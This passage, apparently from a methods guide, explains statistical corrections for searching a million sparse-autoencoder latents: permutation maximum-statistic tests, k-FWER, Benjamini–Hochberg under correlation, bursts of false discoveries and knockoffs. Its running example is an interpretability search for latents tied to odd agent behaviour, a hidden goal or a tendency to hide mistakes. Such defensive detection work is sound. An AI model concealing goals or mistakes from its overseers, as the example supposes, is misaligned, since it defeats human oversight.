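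A search can amount to more independent tests than the data has dimensions. Searching every direction in a two-dimensional plane amounts to about 3.5 independent tests at an FWER of 5 per cent, and about 5 at 0.1 per cent. Dudbridge and Gusnanto's data came from 2,989 people and so could have at most 2,988 eigenvalues above zero, but permutation gave 227,838 effective tests.

If activations vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions, projections onto two random directions typically have a correlation of only about 1/64, positive or negative. A million random directions would then amount to almost a million independent tests at the Bonferroni cutoff. Real latents overlap more, so their effective number is probably lower, but the researcher can't work out how much lower from the layer's dimension. The SAE also sets most activations to zero, so a latent's average activation is not a simple projection,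 and the million averages may span more than 4,096 dimensions.

### What it costs not to know

Not knowing the effective number of tests makes little difference, because the cutoff changes slowly with that number. If the million latents amounted to 100,000 independent tests, the correct two-sided cutoff for z would be 5.03 instead of 5.45. The smallest difference the researcher could detect with 80 per cent power would fall from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.26.

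The gain is larger for effects close to the limit of detection. In the earlier example of 200 real differences of 0.2 standard deviations, the lower cutoff finds about 58 instead of 33. But the researcher could find as many by keeping the Bonferroni cutoff and collecting about 400 more prompts, without knowing anything about the correlations.

Guessing too low is riskier. If she assumes 100,000 tests when the latents amount to a million, her FWER is 40 per cent instead of 5. Chen and colleagues simulated the same tenfold loosening of the significance threshold in genetics, from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷. They found that 18 per cent of the additional discoveries were false with about 20,000 people, compared with 8 per cent with more than 120,000. They consider the looser threshold reasonable for large studies when following up a false lead is cheap.

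If the researcher can't easily collect more prompts, she can use a permutation test to measure the effect of the correlations in her own data instead of guessing it. Otherwise, she can count every latent and use Bonferroni.

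## Can a permutation test measure the chance level of the whole search?

A permutation test can measure the chance level of the whole search if the researcher knows which parts of her data would be interchangeable if there were nothing to find. She shuffles the labels that mark prompts as odd or normal, which breaks any link between the behaviour and the latents, and then repeats the whole search. Any match she finds in the shuffled data is due to chance, so doing this many times shows her how good a chance match can look.

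Westfall and Young turned this idea into a multiple-testing correction in 1993. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls their maximum-statistic procedure by far the most popular resampling method for controlling the FWER. In the running example, it works like this:

1. The researcher scores every latent using the real labels. Here the score is the size of its z-score, ignoring the sign.
2. She shuffles the 2,000 labels, so that a random 1,000 prompts now count as odd, and recomputes all million scores.
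3. She writes down the largest of the million scores and throws the rest away.
4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 until she has 999 shuffled maxima, and adds the maximum from the real labels to make 1,000.
5. She sorts the 1,000 maxima, takes the 950th smallest as her cutoff, and reports every latent whose real score is above it.

Suppose the best latent scores 5.2, and 31 of the 999 shuffled maxima are at least that high. Its adjusted p-value is (31 + 1)/1,000 = 0.032, so she reports it. She wouldn't report it under Bonferroni, because multiplying its ordinary p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁷ by a million tests gives 0.2.

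The procedure works because, if no latent is related to the behaviour, the real labels are equivalent to another random shuffle. The real maximum is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it lands in the top 50 5 per cent of the time.

### Why she doesn't need to know the correlations

The researcher shuffles only the labels, so every prompt keeps all of its million activations. Two latents that rise and fall together in the real data do the same in every shuffle. The cutoff would be near 4.06 for 1,000 latents copied 1,000 times each and near 5.45 for a million independent ones, so in either case she gets roughly the right cutoff without estimating any correlations. She has to use the same shuffle for every latent, because separate shuffles would destroy the correlations.

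She can also estimate the effective number of tests from this result. If 3.2 per cent of searches reach a score of 5.2 by chance, the search is equivalent to about 160,000 independent tests at that threshold. She could not have got this number from the eigenvalue formulas with only 2,000 prompts.

Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, proved that this cutoff approaches the best possible single cutoff as the number of tests grows, if the tests fall into many unrelated blocks and few of the effects are real. In their simulations, with 50 observations per group and up to 10,000 tests, the procedure found 20 to 250 per cent more real effects than Holm's method. The gains were largest with many tests and high correlations. In Hemerik's real-data example, with 4,088 bacterial genes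 measured in 71 samples, Holm's method links 53 genes to vitamin B2 production and the maximum-statistic procedure links 74.

A researcher with a million latents would probably gain less. If her latents amount to 160,000 independent tests, the smallest difference she can reliably detect falls only from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.27.

Because the shuffles set the cutoff from the data, she also doesn't have to trust a normal approximation far into the tails. But the choice of score still affects what she finds. In the earlier case, she had 20 odd prompts and 1,980 normal ones. If her z-scores pool the two groups to estimate the spread, a latent that fires on a single prompt scores about 10 whenever a shuffle puts that prompt among the 20 odd ones, which happens 1 per cent of the time. With a few thousand such latents, almost every shuffle has a maximum of 10 or more, so she misses a common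 latent with a real score of 8. The test still controls the FWER, but it is nearly useless for finding common latents. She can avoid this by scoring each latent with its exact p-value and recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle. She can also drop latents that fire too rarely, as long as she uses only their total counts to decide which to drop.

### How many shuffles it takes

With 999 shuffles, the smallest adjusted p-value she can get is 1/1,000, whether she tests ten latents or a million. Hemerik shows that the procedure can't report anything with fewer than 1/α arrangements, so she needs at least 19 shuffles plus the real labels to use a 5 per cent level. More shuffles make the cutoff less noisy. With 999, an adjusted p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007, so whether a borderline latent passes might depend on which shuffles she drew.

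The researcher could instead run a separate permutation test for each latent and apply Bonferroni to the results. She would then need p-values as small as 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the smallest p-value that B shuffles can give is 1/(B + 1). Setting this equal to 5 × 10⁻⁸ gives

B + 1 = 1/(5 × 10⁻⁸) = 20,000,000

so she would need about 20 million shuffles. The language model doesn't have to run again in either case, because the activations stay the same. Recomputing a million averages over 2,000 prompts 1,000 times takes about 2 × 10¹² multiplications, which a single graphics processor can do in minutes. Twenty million shuffles would take 20,000 times as long.

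Hemerik shows the same difference with five cars and ten variables that might be related to fuel economy. There are only 120 ways to shuffle five cars. At a 10 per cent level, the maximum-statistic procedure reports two of the ten variables. Bonferroni on separate two-sided permutation tests can't report any, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/60, and multiplying it by ten gives 1/6, which is above 10 per cent.

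### When some latents really do differ

So far we have assumed the global null. Controlling the error rate only in that case is called weak control. A researcher who hopes to find a real effect needs strong control, which keeps the FWER below 5 per cent whichever null hypotheses are true.

Westfall and Young's condition for this is subset pivotality. It requires the p-values of any group of latents whose null hypotheses are true to have the same joint distribution whether or not other latents really differ between odd and normal prompts. Meinshausen and colleagues show that this holds when each test uses only the labels and the measurements of its own variable, as in the running example. It would fail if the researcher tested every pair of latents for correlation with each other. Even if latent A's true correlations with B and C are both zero, the correlation between B and C affects how the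 estimates of those two correlations vary together. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) notes that a weaker version of the condition is enough for procedures that use only maxima.

Like Bonferroni, the procedure has a step-down version. The researcher reports every latent above the cutoff, removes those latents, and takes the maxima again over the remaining ones, using the same shuffles. The new cutoff cannot be higher, so a few more latents may pass. She repeats this until no new latents pass.

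Hemerik's short proof that this is safe starts with a cutoff calculated from the truly idle latents alone. With a probability of at least 95 per cent, none of those latents has a real score above it. In that case, no idle latent passes the first step, because the actual cutoff takes the maximum over those latents and others, and so is at least as high. The first step then removes only latents that really differ, so the same argument applies to each later step.

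In a large search with few real effects, the extra steps hardly matter, because removing 200 of a million latents barely changes the maxima. Meinshausen and colleagues found very little difference between the two versions in their simulations.

Shuffling also assumes that an idle latent's activations have the same distribution on odd and normal prompts, including the same spread, which is slightly stronger than assuming equal means. With 1,000 prompts in each group, a difference in spread has little effect on the test. But with 20 odd prompts and 1,980 normal ones, if a latent varies twice as much on the odd prompts, the true standard error of its difference in means is nearly twice what the shuffles imply. The latent can then pass even if its mean is the same in both groups. Estimating the spread separately in each group helps in large samples, but 20 prompts may be too few.

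### What she is allowed to shuffle

Labels are exchangeable if, under the null hypothesis, every reassignment of them was as likely as the real one. A researcher can easily violate this condition without noticing.

Suppose her 2,000 prompts come from 100 templates, with 20 prompts in each, and half of the templates make the agent behave oddly. Many latents respond to a template's wording, so a latent's activations on two prompts from the same template might have a correlation of 0.3. The standard error of the difference between the group means is then about 2.6 times what it would be with 2,000 unrelated prompts. Shuffling individual prompts splits each template between the two groups, so the shuffled maxima don't include this extra variation. Her cutoff of around 5.45 would then be only about 2.1 true standard errors, and roughly 35,000 of a million idle latents would pass.

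To fix this, she can shuffle the labels of whole templates, so that all 20 prompts in a template move together. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 templates out of 100, so she won't run out of arrangements. She loses power, because her sample is closer to 100 independent observations than to 2,000. She can also group repeated answers to one prompt, or successive turns of one conversation, with the same loss of power.

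If every template contains both odd and normal examples, she can shuffle the labels within templates instead. With the 35 pairs of completions that Dupre la Tour and Mossing used, a shuffle would swap the two labels in a random selection of the pairs, giving 2³⁵ (about 34 billion) arrangements. Shuffling within pairs also removes any differences between the prompts.

The researcher must sample from all the arrangements that her null hypothesis allows, not only those that divide the truly odd prompts evenly between the two shuffled groups. Hemerik warns that picking a subset of shuffles can make the test much too strict or much too lenient, because the proof that the test is valid depends on the real labels being a typical member of the set.

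A claim about training needs a different unit again. Say the researcher fine-tunes three models on bad advice and three on good advice, applies the same SAE to all six, and wants to show that bad advice raises the activity of some latent. More prompts won't help, because what varies under this null hypothesis is which models received the bad advice. There are only

C(6, 3) = 20

ways to choose three models out of six. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.05 if she looks only for increases. If she looks for changes in either direction, it is 0.1, because swapping all six labels gives the same absolute differences.

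With a million latents, even perfect separation of the models is weak evidence. An idle latent has a 1/20 chance of being more active in all three bad-advice models than in any of the other three, so about 50,000 idle latents will separate the models perfectly. Comparing four models with four others gives 70 arrangements and a smallest two-sided p-value of 0.029. Comparing seven with seven gives 3,432 arrangements, which is enough for an adjusted p-value below 0.001, though only a very large and consistent effect would produce one.

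### Repeating everything that used the labels

The maxima from the shuffled data give the chance level only for the steps of the search that the researcher repeats on each shuffle. If she repeats only the last part, they don't give the chance level of the whole search.

Suppose a researcher ranks a million latents by their difference between odd and normal prompts, keeps the top 1,000, and runs the maximum-statistic procedure on only those. If the latents were independent, her cutoff would be about 4.06, which is right for 1,000 latents chosen in advance. But she chose hers for their large differences, and even if none of the million latents has a real difference, about 50 will score above 4.06. All of those will be in her top 1,000, so she will report about 50 false discoveries with an apparent FWER of 5 per cent. To correct this, she has to rank all million latents again in every shuffle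 and keep that shuffle's own top 1,000.

She also has to repeat any other choice that depended on the labels each time she shuffles them. If she tried three layers and kept the best one, she has to try all three on every shuffle and keep the best one for that shuffle. If she compared mean activation with maximum activation and chose whichever separated the prompts better, she has to make that choice again on every shuffle too. She doesn't have to retrain an SAE that someone trained on other text, or repeat a filter based only on how often each latent fires, because neither used the labels.

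With a permutation test, a researcher can correct for a complicated search without working out its mathematics, provided that she can write the search as a program. Steering the top latents inside every shuffle would take a lot of compute. Her judgement that a latent "looks like secrecy" is even harder to include, because she can't easily repeat it 999 times. Shuffling the labels also leaves the trained network unchanged, so the test can't show whether the search would do as well on a randomly initialised network.

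### Allowing a few false discoveries

The procedure can also limit the probability of k or more false discoveries, called the k-familywise error rate (k-FWER), which is the ordinary FWER when k = 1. The only change is to record the k-th largest score in each shuffle instead of the largest.

In the earlier example of 200 real differences, loosening Bonferroni to allow up to nine false discoveries found about 58 of them. Using the tenth-largest score in each shuffle would find about 94 if the latents are independent. The gain shrinks when latents overlap heavily, because false discoveries then come in groups. If each latent had 1,000 copies, the ten largest scores in a shuffle would be identical, so allowing nine false discoveries would not help.

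*Control of generalized error rates in multiple testing* (Romano and Wolf, 2007) gives the step-down version, which is more complicated when k is above 1. Up to k − 1 of the latents reported in the first step may be false discoveries, so the researcher can't remove them all, and the next cutoff has to allow for some of them being false. If fewer than k latents pass in the first step, she stops.

Romano and Wolf also use k-FWER to limit the false discovery proportion in a single search. The researcher runs the procedure with k = 1, then 2, then 3, and stops at the first k for which k divided by one more than the number of discoveries exceeds a chosen limit, such as 10 per cent. Hemerik applies this to the 4,088 genes and gets 201 discoveries, with 95 per cent confidence that at least 181 are real. Controlling the false discovery rate can't support such a statement about a single list.

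The shuffles can also give an upper limit on the number of false positives at a cutoff she fixed in advance. Suppose 2,500 latents have p-values below 0.001 with the real labels. She counts how many pass in each shuffle and finds that the 950th smallest of the 1,000 counts is 1,800. She can then say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1,800 of the 2,500 are false, so at least 700 are real, although she can't say which.

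### Carlson's search through survey answers

Carlson's *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025, revised September 2026) applies these methods to SAE latents. The texts are answers and emails that people wrote in economics experiments, and the labels show which treatment each person received. The problem is otherwise much like the running example, because Carlson wants to find differences that nobody named in advance.

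Carlson passes each text through a language model with an existing SAE of roughly 10,000 latents and records only whether each latent fires anywhere in the text. Carlson then drops the latents that fire in every text or no text of a given dataset, which is about half of them, and tests the rest with Romano and Wolf's step-down procedure. A language model describes each latent that passes, and a second model checks on separate texts whether the description predicts where the latent fires.

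Instead of shuffling labels, Carlson gets the cutoffs from a bootstrap, a method that simulates new samples from the existing one. In each round, Carlson draws a random number from a normal distribution for each text, multiplies the text's deviations from the average by that number, and adds up the results over all texts. Using the same random numbers for every latent preserves the correlations between latents, as a shuffle does. *Valid Simultaneous Inference in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) notes that this takes less computation than an ordinary bootstrap because the researcher fits the model only once. The method also works for regressions with control variables, which Carlson needs for two of the three studies.

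In those studies, Andre and colleagues gave people explanations of inflation or news articles about it, Bursztyn and colleagues asked why someone might oppose defunding the police, and Noy and Zhang gave some professionals ChatGPT for a writing task. The table shows how many latents passed at the 5 per cent level.

| Experiment | Texts | Latents tested | Discoveries, k = 1 | Discoveries, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
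| Andre and colleagues, expert explanation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Andre and colleagues, news articles | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Noy and Zhang | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

Accounting for correlation helped surprisingly little. Bonferroni would have given 97 discoveries instead of 106 in the first experiment, and the same three in the second. Most of the gain came from allowing up to four false discoveries. With 17 discoveries at k = 5, Carlson can be about 95 per cent confident that at least 13 are real.

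The discoveries often repeat each other. In the ChatGPT experiment, three separate latents respond to the phrase "I hope this email finds you well", so the 128 discoveries represent far fewer distinct findings. Some discoveries are also trivial. One of the three latents that passed at k = 1 in the news experiment responds to "a" or "an" before the word "result".

The theory behind the cutoffs makes several assumptions. The texts must be independent draws from one population, and the SAE must not depend on them. No latent's variance may be close to zero, which is awkward for latents that fire on only a few texts. Carlson also needs k to stay small as the sample grows, and the sample to be large enough that, for n texts and p latents,

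log⁵(pn)/n

is close to zero. Belloni, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *High-Dimensional Econometrics and Regularized GMM*, had already proved that the method controls the ordinary FWER with more hypotheses than observations, and Carlson extends this to k above 1.

With 758 texts and 5,420 latents, the expression is about 1,080, so the theorem gives little reason to trust the cutoffs at this sample size. The cutoffs aren't necessarily wrong, since the condition describes what happens as samples grow and can't be applied precisely to any one sample.

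Carlson suggests a more practical check, assigning fake treatments at random to see whether the procedure reports too many latents. The procedure passed this check in the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, even with k above 1,700. This placebo check is close to a permutation test. In a simple randomised experiment without control variables, a researcher could test whether the treatment had any effect by taking the cutoff directly from the shuffles, without relying on a large-sample theorem.

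Carlson's bootstrap assumes independent texts, and prompts built from templates violate that assumption. A researcher using such prompts would have to draw one random number per template instead of one per prompt, and her effective sample size would again be closer to the number of templates than to the number of prompts.

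## Does Benjamini–Hochberg control false discoveries when latents are correlated?

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard way to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), can exceed its target FDR when latents are correlated, but the known excess is small. In the worst published examples with two-sided tests, the FDR is about 12 per cent when the target is 10 per cent. More seriously, correlation can cause an occasional search to return almost entirely false discoveries while the FDR, an average over searches, stays near its target.

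Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the procedure in 1995. A researcher chooses a level q, sorts her m p-values from smallest to largest, and compares the r-th smallest with

q × r/m

She finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at or below this cutoff, then reports the r latents with the smallest p-values, even if some of them missed their own cutoffs. With q = 0.1 and a million latents, the first cutoff is 10⁻⁷ and the hundredth is 10⁻⁵. She needs all the p-values before she can sort them, so if the hypotheses arrive one at a time, she needs an online procedure instead.

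The cutoff loosens as the list of discoveries gets longer because a longer list can contain more false entries at the same proportion. At a cutoff of 10⁻⁵, a million idle latents produce about ten false discoveries. If 100 latents pass, about 10 per cent of them are probably false.

The table applies three corrections to the earlier example, in which 200 of the million latents really differ between odd and normal prompts by 0.2 standard deviations. The figures assume that the latents are independent.

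| Method | Typical cutoff for p | Real differences found (of 200) | False discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, FWER 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 33 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, FDR 10% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 54 | 0.4 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, FDR 10% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 107 | 12 |

### Independent and positively dependent latents

The proof for independent latents is short. Take one idle latent and hold the other p-values fixed. They determine how many latents, r, the researcher will report if she reports this one. She reports it only if its p-value is at most qr/m, which has a probability of qr/m. It then makes up 1/r of her list, so it adds

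(qr/m) × (1/r) = q/m

to the expected false share. The length of the list cancels out. If m₀ of the latents are idle, they add up to q × m₀/m, which is never more than q.

In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli extended the guarantee to latents with positive regression dependence. Under this condition, when an idle latent's p-value is smaller, the other p-values tend to be smaller too, or at least no larger. False discoveries then tend to appear in long lists, where each one makes up a smaller share of the total.

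One-sided tests with normally distributed statistics meet the condition if no idle latent is negatively correlated with any other latent. But the researcher in the running example uses two-sided tests, because she is as interested in latents that become less active on odd prompts as in those that become more active.

Suppose an idle latent is positively correlated with a latent that really is more active on odd prompts. If the idle latent scores +4 by chance, the other latent probably scores higher than usual and gets a smaller p-value, whereas if the idle latent scores −4, the other probably scores lower and gets a larger p-value. The idle latent has the same p-value in both cases, so positive regression dependence can fail even when every correlation is positive.

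### A correction for any dependence

Benjamini and Yekutieli also worked out how bad things can get with no assumption about dependence. Divide the p-values between 0 and q into m slices, each q/m wide. An idle latent lands in any given slice with a probability of q/m. If it lands in slice r, the researcher can report it only if her list has at least r entries, so it makes up at most 1/r of the list. Adding up the slices gives at most

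(q/m) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

for each idle latent. The sum in brackets is about 14.4 for a million tests. The researcher can therefore guarantee an FDR of 10 per cent under any dependence by running Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.1/14.4, or about 0.7 per cent. This is the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. In the example, it halves the number of real differences she finds, from 107 to 54.

The worst case requires an unusual kind of dependence, in which each false discovery appears only when the list of discoveries is just long enough to include it. Statisticians have therefore long suspected that the correction is far too strict for ordinary correlated data.

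### The conjecture that failed in 2026

For about twenty years, many statisticians believed that Benjamini–Hochberg controlled the FDR for two-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, whatever their correlations. Nobody had proved it, but extensive simulations supported it, and in 2010 Benjamini called the evidence convincing.

Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, refuted the conjecture in July. The counterexample has three groups of tests, and a single random number Z, drawn once per search from a standard normal distribution, shifts all of them:

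| Group | Share of tests | Average statistic when Z = 0 | Shift when Z rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 96% | 0 | +0.3 |
| Weaker real effects | 1% | 2.4 | −0.3 |
| Stronger real effects | 3% | 4.4 | −0.72 |

At a level of 1 per cent, Benjamini–Hochberg can have a false discovery rate above 1.04 per cent once there are enough tests, even if the correlation between any two null statistics is only 0.09.

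The example works because a two-sided test counts large scores of either sign. When Z is far from zero in either direction, the idle statistics are no longer centred on zero, so more of them have small p-values. If Z is −2, the real effects also grow, so the procedure finds more real effects and loosens its cutoff while false positives are more common. By direct calculation from Dobriban's formulas, about 2.5 per cent of the list is then false, compared with 0.5 per cent when Z is zero. If Z is +2, the real effects shrink, which leaves fewer true discoveries to dilute the false ones, and about 3.4 per cent of the list is false. Averaged over all values of Z, the share is slightly above 1 per cent.

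The excess in FDR is small enough that simulations missed it. Dobriban simulated 100,000 datasets each for 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tests, with a sampling scheme that covered the rare values of Z evenly. The estimated FDR with 20,000 tests was 1.036 per cent, clearly above 1 per cent, but the results for the two smaller sizes were inconclusive.

Dobriban gave GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, the definition of the procedure and asked it to prove or disprove the conjecture. After about 90 minutes it returned the example, the proof and a program that checks the final inequality with strict bounds on rounding error. Dobriban then checked the whole argument.

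### How large is the excess?

*How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, October 2026) constructs worse examples. The table shows the FDR they approach at common target levels.

| Level | FDR, two-sided tests | FDR, one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.36% | 1.83% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 15.2% |
| 20% | 23.1% | 28.0% |

The one-sided examples need negative correlations between idle and real effects. The two-sided ones work with positive correlations throughout.

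Lei also proved that no fixed multiple of the level is a safe upper limit. As q shrinks, the ratio of the FDR to q in the two-sided examples grows roughly like

√log(1/q) / (2√π)

which has no upper bound. But it grows extremely slowly. By Lei's formula, the two-sided examples reach twice the level only when the level is below about one in a billion, and nobody runs a search at such a level.

Lyu and Wang (2026), in *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence*, studied small numbers of one-sided tests. Real effects add true discoveries, which lowers the false share, but they also loosen the cutoff, which lets in more false discoveries. With up to three tests, the FDR is highest when every null hypothesis is true. With eight, Lyu and Wang constructed a case with six true nulls and two real effects in which the FDR is 1.05 times the level. If a single random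 number determines all the test statistics, the ratio of FDR to level can approach about 1.134 as the number of tests grows, but never exceeds that limit for levels below 50 per cent.

They also found that if every null hypothesis is true and no correlation is positive, a procedure set to 5 per cent reports any discoveries at most 5.147 per cent of the time, however many tests there are.

These results suggest that the excess is a minor concern at the levels researchers use. A cautious researcher could run Benjamini–Hochberg at 8 per cent, which would keep the false discovery rate just under 10 per cent even in Lei's two-sided examples. She would still find about 102 of her 200 real differences, nearly twice as many as with Benjamini–Yekutieli.

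This isn't a guarantee, because Lei's figures show the FDR only in particular examples, and other patterns of correlation may be worse. Lei proved that the growth rate above is the worst possible when the correlations come from one shared factor, and conjectured the same for all normally distributed statistics. The theory also assumes exact p-values. A normal approximation is less of a problem for Benjamini–Hochberg than for Bonferroni here, since the p-values need to be accurate near 10⁻⁵ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁸, but it can still be too inaccurate for very sparse latents.

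### Do correlations between latents fade with distance?

Later in November, Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, proved an upper limit on the FDR that doesn't grow with the number of tests. It applies to one-sided and two-sided tests, with correlations of either sign, if the correlation between tests i and j is never larger in size than

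C / [log(|i − j| + e)]^(1+ε)

for some fixed positive C and ε, where e is about 2.718. In other words, correlations must fade as tests get further apart in the list, though they can fade very slowly.

The limit is of little practical use. In the cases that Shang and Guo calculated, when every null hypothesis is true, it only guarantees an FDR below about 97 to 100 per cent for a procedure set to 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, it is no better than the Benjamini–Yekutieli limit for a million tests. The simulations are more encouraging. With up to about a million tests and every null hypothesis true, the FDR stayed between 9 and 11 per cent at a level of 10 per cent and didn't grow with the number of tests. But they used very weak correlations, below 0.1 even between neighbours.

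Latents probably don't fit the condition well. Benjamini–Hochberg ignores the order of the tests, so the researcher can arrange her latents however she likes. If latents were correlated only within small groups, she could put each group together, and the condition would hold. Shang and Guo show that it holds for independent blocks of limited size. It fails for blocks that keep growing, which is a concern if larger SAEs split the same concept into more and more latents. It also fails if one factor affects every test by at least some fixed amount.

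Prompt length, for example, could be such a factor. If it gave every pair of latents a correlation of 0.1, the condition with ε = 0.5 would require a C of about 5 for a million latents, 50 times the largest value in the simulations. Even the small correlations between random directions, about 1/64 in size, don't fade, whatever order she puts the directions in.

The researcher can use her 2,000 prompts to check for a strong shared factor, even though they are too few to estimate the whole correlation matrix. If her million latents were independent, the nonzero eigenvalues of their sample correlation matrix would all be roughly 460 to 550. A factor that accounts for 10 per cent of the latents' variance would produce an eigenvalue of about 100,000.

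### Bursts of false discoveries

A strong shared factor is a problem even if the FDR stays below its target, because it can make the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure "bursty". Kluger and Owen (2021) use this term in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion* to mean that the procedure usually gives few or no false discoveries but occasionally gives a great many at once.

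One study took data on 22,283 genes from 37 people, some of whom had Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and fitted a model in which three shared factors explain the correlations between genes. It then simulated 25,000 searches at an FDR level of 10 per cent, with real effects in about a tenth of the genes. The FDR stayed below that level, but the false discovery proportion varied widely between individual searches. Almost all of this variation came from the shared factors, as the variance between different draws of the factors was about 325 times the variance within a single draw.

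When Kluger and Owen replaced the factors with a design in which genes were correlated only within separate blocks of 100, the false discovery proportion stayed close to its average, even with a correlation of 0.5 inside each block. Dividing all the correlations in the factor model by ten also removed the worst bursts of false discoveries.

Bursts are easy to produce in the running example. Suppose one shared factor W gives the idle latents a correlation of 0.1 with each other and also shifts the 200 real latents. W might reflect how much longer the odd prompts happen to be than the normal ones in this particular sample. Direct calculation for two-sided tests at a level of 10 per cent gives these approximate results:

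| Value of W | Real discoveries | False discoveries | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50 | 25 | 33% |
| 0 | 106 | 4 | 3% |
| 1 | 137 | 12 | 8% |
| 2 | 165 | 78 | 32% |
| 3 | 192 | 1,560 | 89% |

The average false share over all values of W is just under 10 per cent, so the procedure controls the FDR. But in about one search in 22, W is further than 2 from zero, and roughly a third or more of the list is false. In about one search in 740, W is above 3, and the researcher gets a list of more than 1,700 latents and can't tell from the list itself that most of them are false.

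Kluger and Owen found that bursts are worse when real effects are rare. If the number of real effects grows more slowly than the square root of the number of tests, the share of false discoveries in a burst approaches 100 per cent as the number of tests grows. For a million tests, the square root is 1,000, and a hidden goal might affect far fewer latents.

When every null hypothesis is true, the FDR equals the familywise error rate (FWER). *On Asymptotic Behaviors of Stepwise Multiple Testing Procedures* (Dey, 2022) compares methods in this case, for one-sided tests with the same positive correlation between every pair. As the number of tests grows, the FWER falls to zero for Bonferroni's and Holm's methods, but not for Benjamini–Hochberg. In the example, a W of 3 would produce several hundred discoveries even if none of the million latents were real. Hundreds of discoveries can therefore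 all be false when the latents share a strong factor.

To protect herself, she can use Romano and Wolf's method on shuffled labels, which limits the false discovery proportion in a single search rather than its average across searches. Or she can estimate the shared factors, subtract them from the activations and then run Benjamini–Hochberg, which Kluger and Owen expect to reduce bursts of false discoveries. But if the hidden goal changes thousands of latents at once, it may look like a shared factor, and subtracting it would remove the effect she is looking for.

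### When one feature fills the list

Even when the share of false discoveries matches the target, the list can mislead, because Benjamini–Hochberg counts latents, while researchers usually care about distinct claims. Suppose an SAE has split one real feature, such as a tendency to hide mistakes, into 90 nearly identical latents. Benjamini–Hochberg, run at 10 per cent, returns all 90, plus ten unrelated latents that passed by chance.

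The false discovery proportion is 10/100, the intended 10 per cent. But the list contains only 11 distinct findings, one for the real feature and one for each false latent. If she writes a paragraph about each finding, ten of the 11 paragraphs, or about 91 per cent, will be wrong.

The copies also raise the p-value cutoff, which lets in more false discoveries. With 100 discoveries, the cutoff is 0.1 × 100/1,000,000 = 10⁻⁵, and a million idle latents produce about ten p-values that small. If the SAE had represented the feature with a single latent, the cutoff would usually have been 10⁻⁷, with about 0.1 false discoveries expected.

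Ninety copies is an extreme case, but published searches do return duplicates, such as Wang and colleagues' sarcasm latents and Carlson's email-greeting latents.

Clustering the discoveries afterwards doesn't fix the problem, because the 10 per cent limit applies to latents, not to clusters. The researcher should cluster the latents first and test each cluster once. She can cluster latents that have similar directions or fire on the same prompts, as long as she doesn't look at which prompts were odd. The null hypothesis for a cluster is that none of its latents is associated with the behaviour.

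She also needs one p-value per cluster. The safest choice is Bonferroni within the cluster, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of latents and works under any correlation. For near-copies, she can instead average their activations and test the average, which loses less power. Averaging works badly if some latents in the cluster rise on odd prompts while others fall, because the changes cancel.

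Suppose she sorts the million latents into 50,000 clusters, one of which contains all 90 copies. If that cluster is the only discovery, its p-value cutoff is 0.1/50,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. The best copy needs a z-score of about 5.6 if she uses Bonferroni inside the cluster, while the cluster's average needs only about 4.75 if she tests that instead. Either way, she should expect about 0.1 false clusters alongside the real one, instead of ten false latents.

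The result depends on how she draws the clusters. If they are too small, copies of one feature end up in several of them and the counting problem returns. If they are too large, a cluster might contain features for both hiding mistakes and apologising for them, and she couldn't tell from a significant result which one matters. Clusters can also share a factor such as prompt length, so testing by cluster doesn't remove the risk of bursts.

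## Do knockoffs and e-values avoid the correlation problem?

Knockoffs and e-values can both control the false discovery rate (FDR) no matter how strongly the latents are correlated. Knockoffs, however, require an accurate model of how all the latents vary together, which is very hard to get for an SAE. With e-values, a researcher needs stronger evidence for each latent, so she finds fewer real effects.

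### How knockoffs work

A knockoff is a random decoy for a latent. It mimics the latent's relationships with all the other latents but adds no information about the label. If a latent can't beat its decoy at predicting which prompts are odd, the researcher has no reason to report it. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, introduced model-X knockoffs, the version that suits a search through latents. In the running example, it works like this:

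1. The researcher generates a decoy value for every latent on every prompt, using the activations but not the labels. If she swaps any set of latents with their decoys, the joint distribution of all the columns must stay the same. The decoy of latent A therefore has the same correlation with latent B as A itself has.
2. She fits one model that predicts the label from all the latents and decoys together. She would typically use the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero.
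3. For each latent, she subtracts the size of the decoy's coefficient from the size of the latent's own. The result, W, is positive if the latent wins and negative if the decoy wins.
4. She finds the smallest t above zero for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and reports every latent with W ≥ t.

If a latent is idle, meaning it gives no information about the label beyond what the other latents give, swapping it with its decoy leaves the distribution of the whole dataset, including the labels, unchanged. Its W is then equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of decoys that win by at least t estimates the number of idle latents that win by at least t. The extra 1 makes the FDR guarantee exact.

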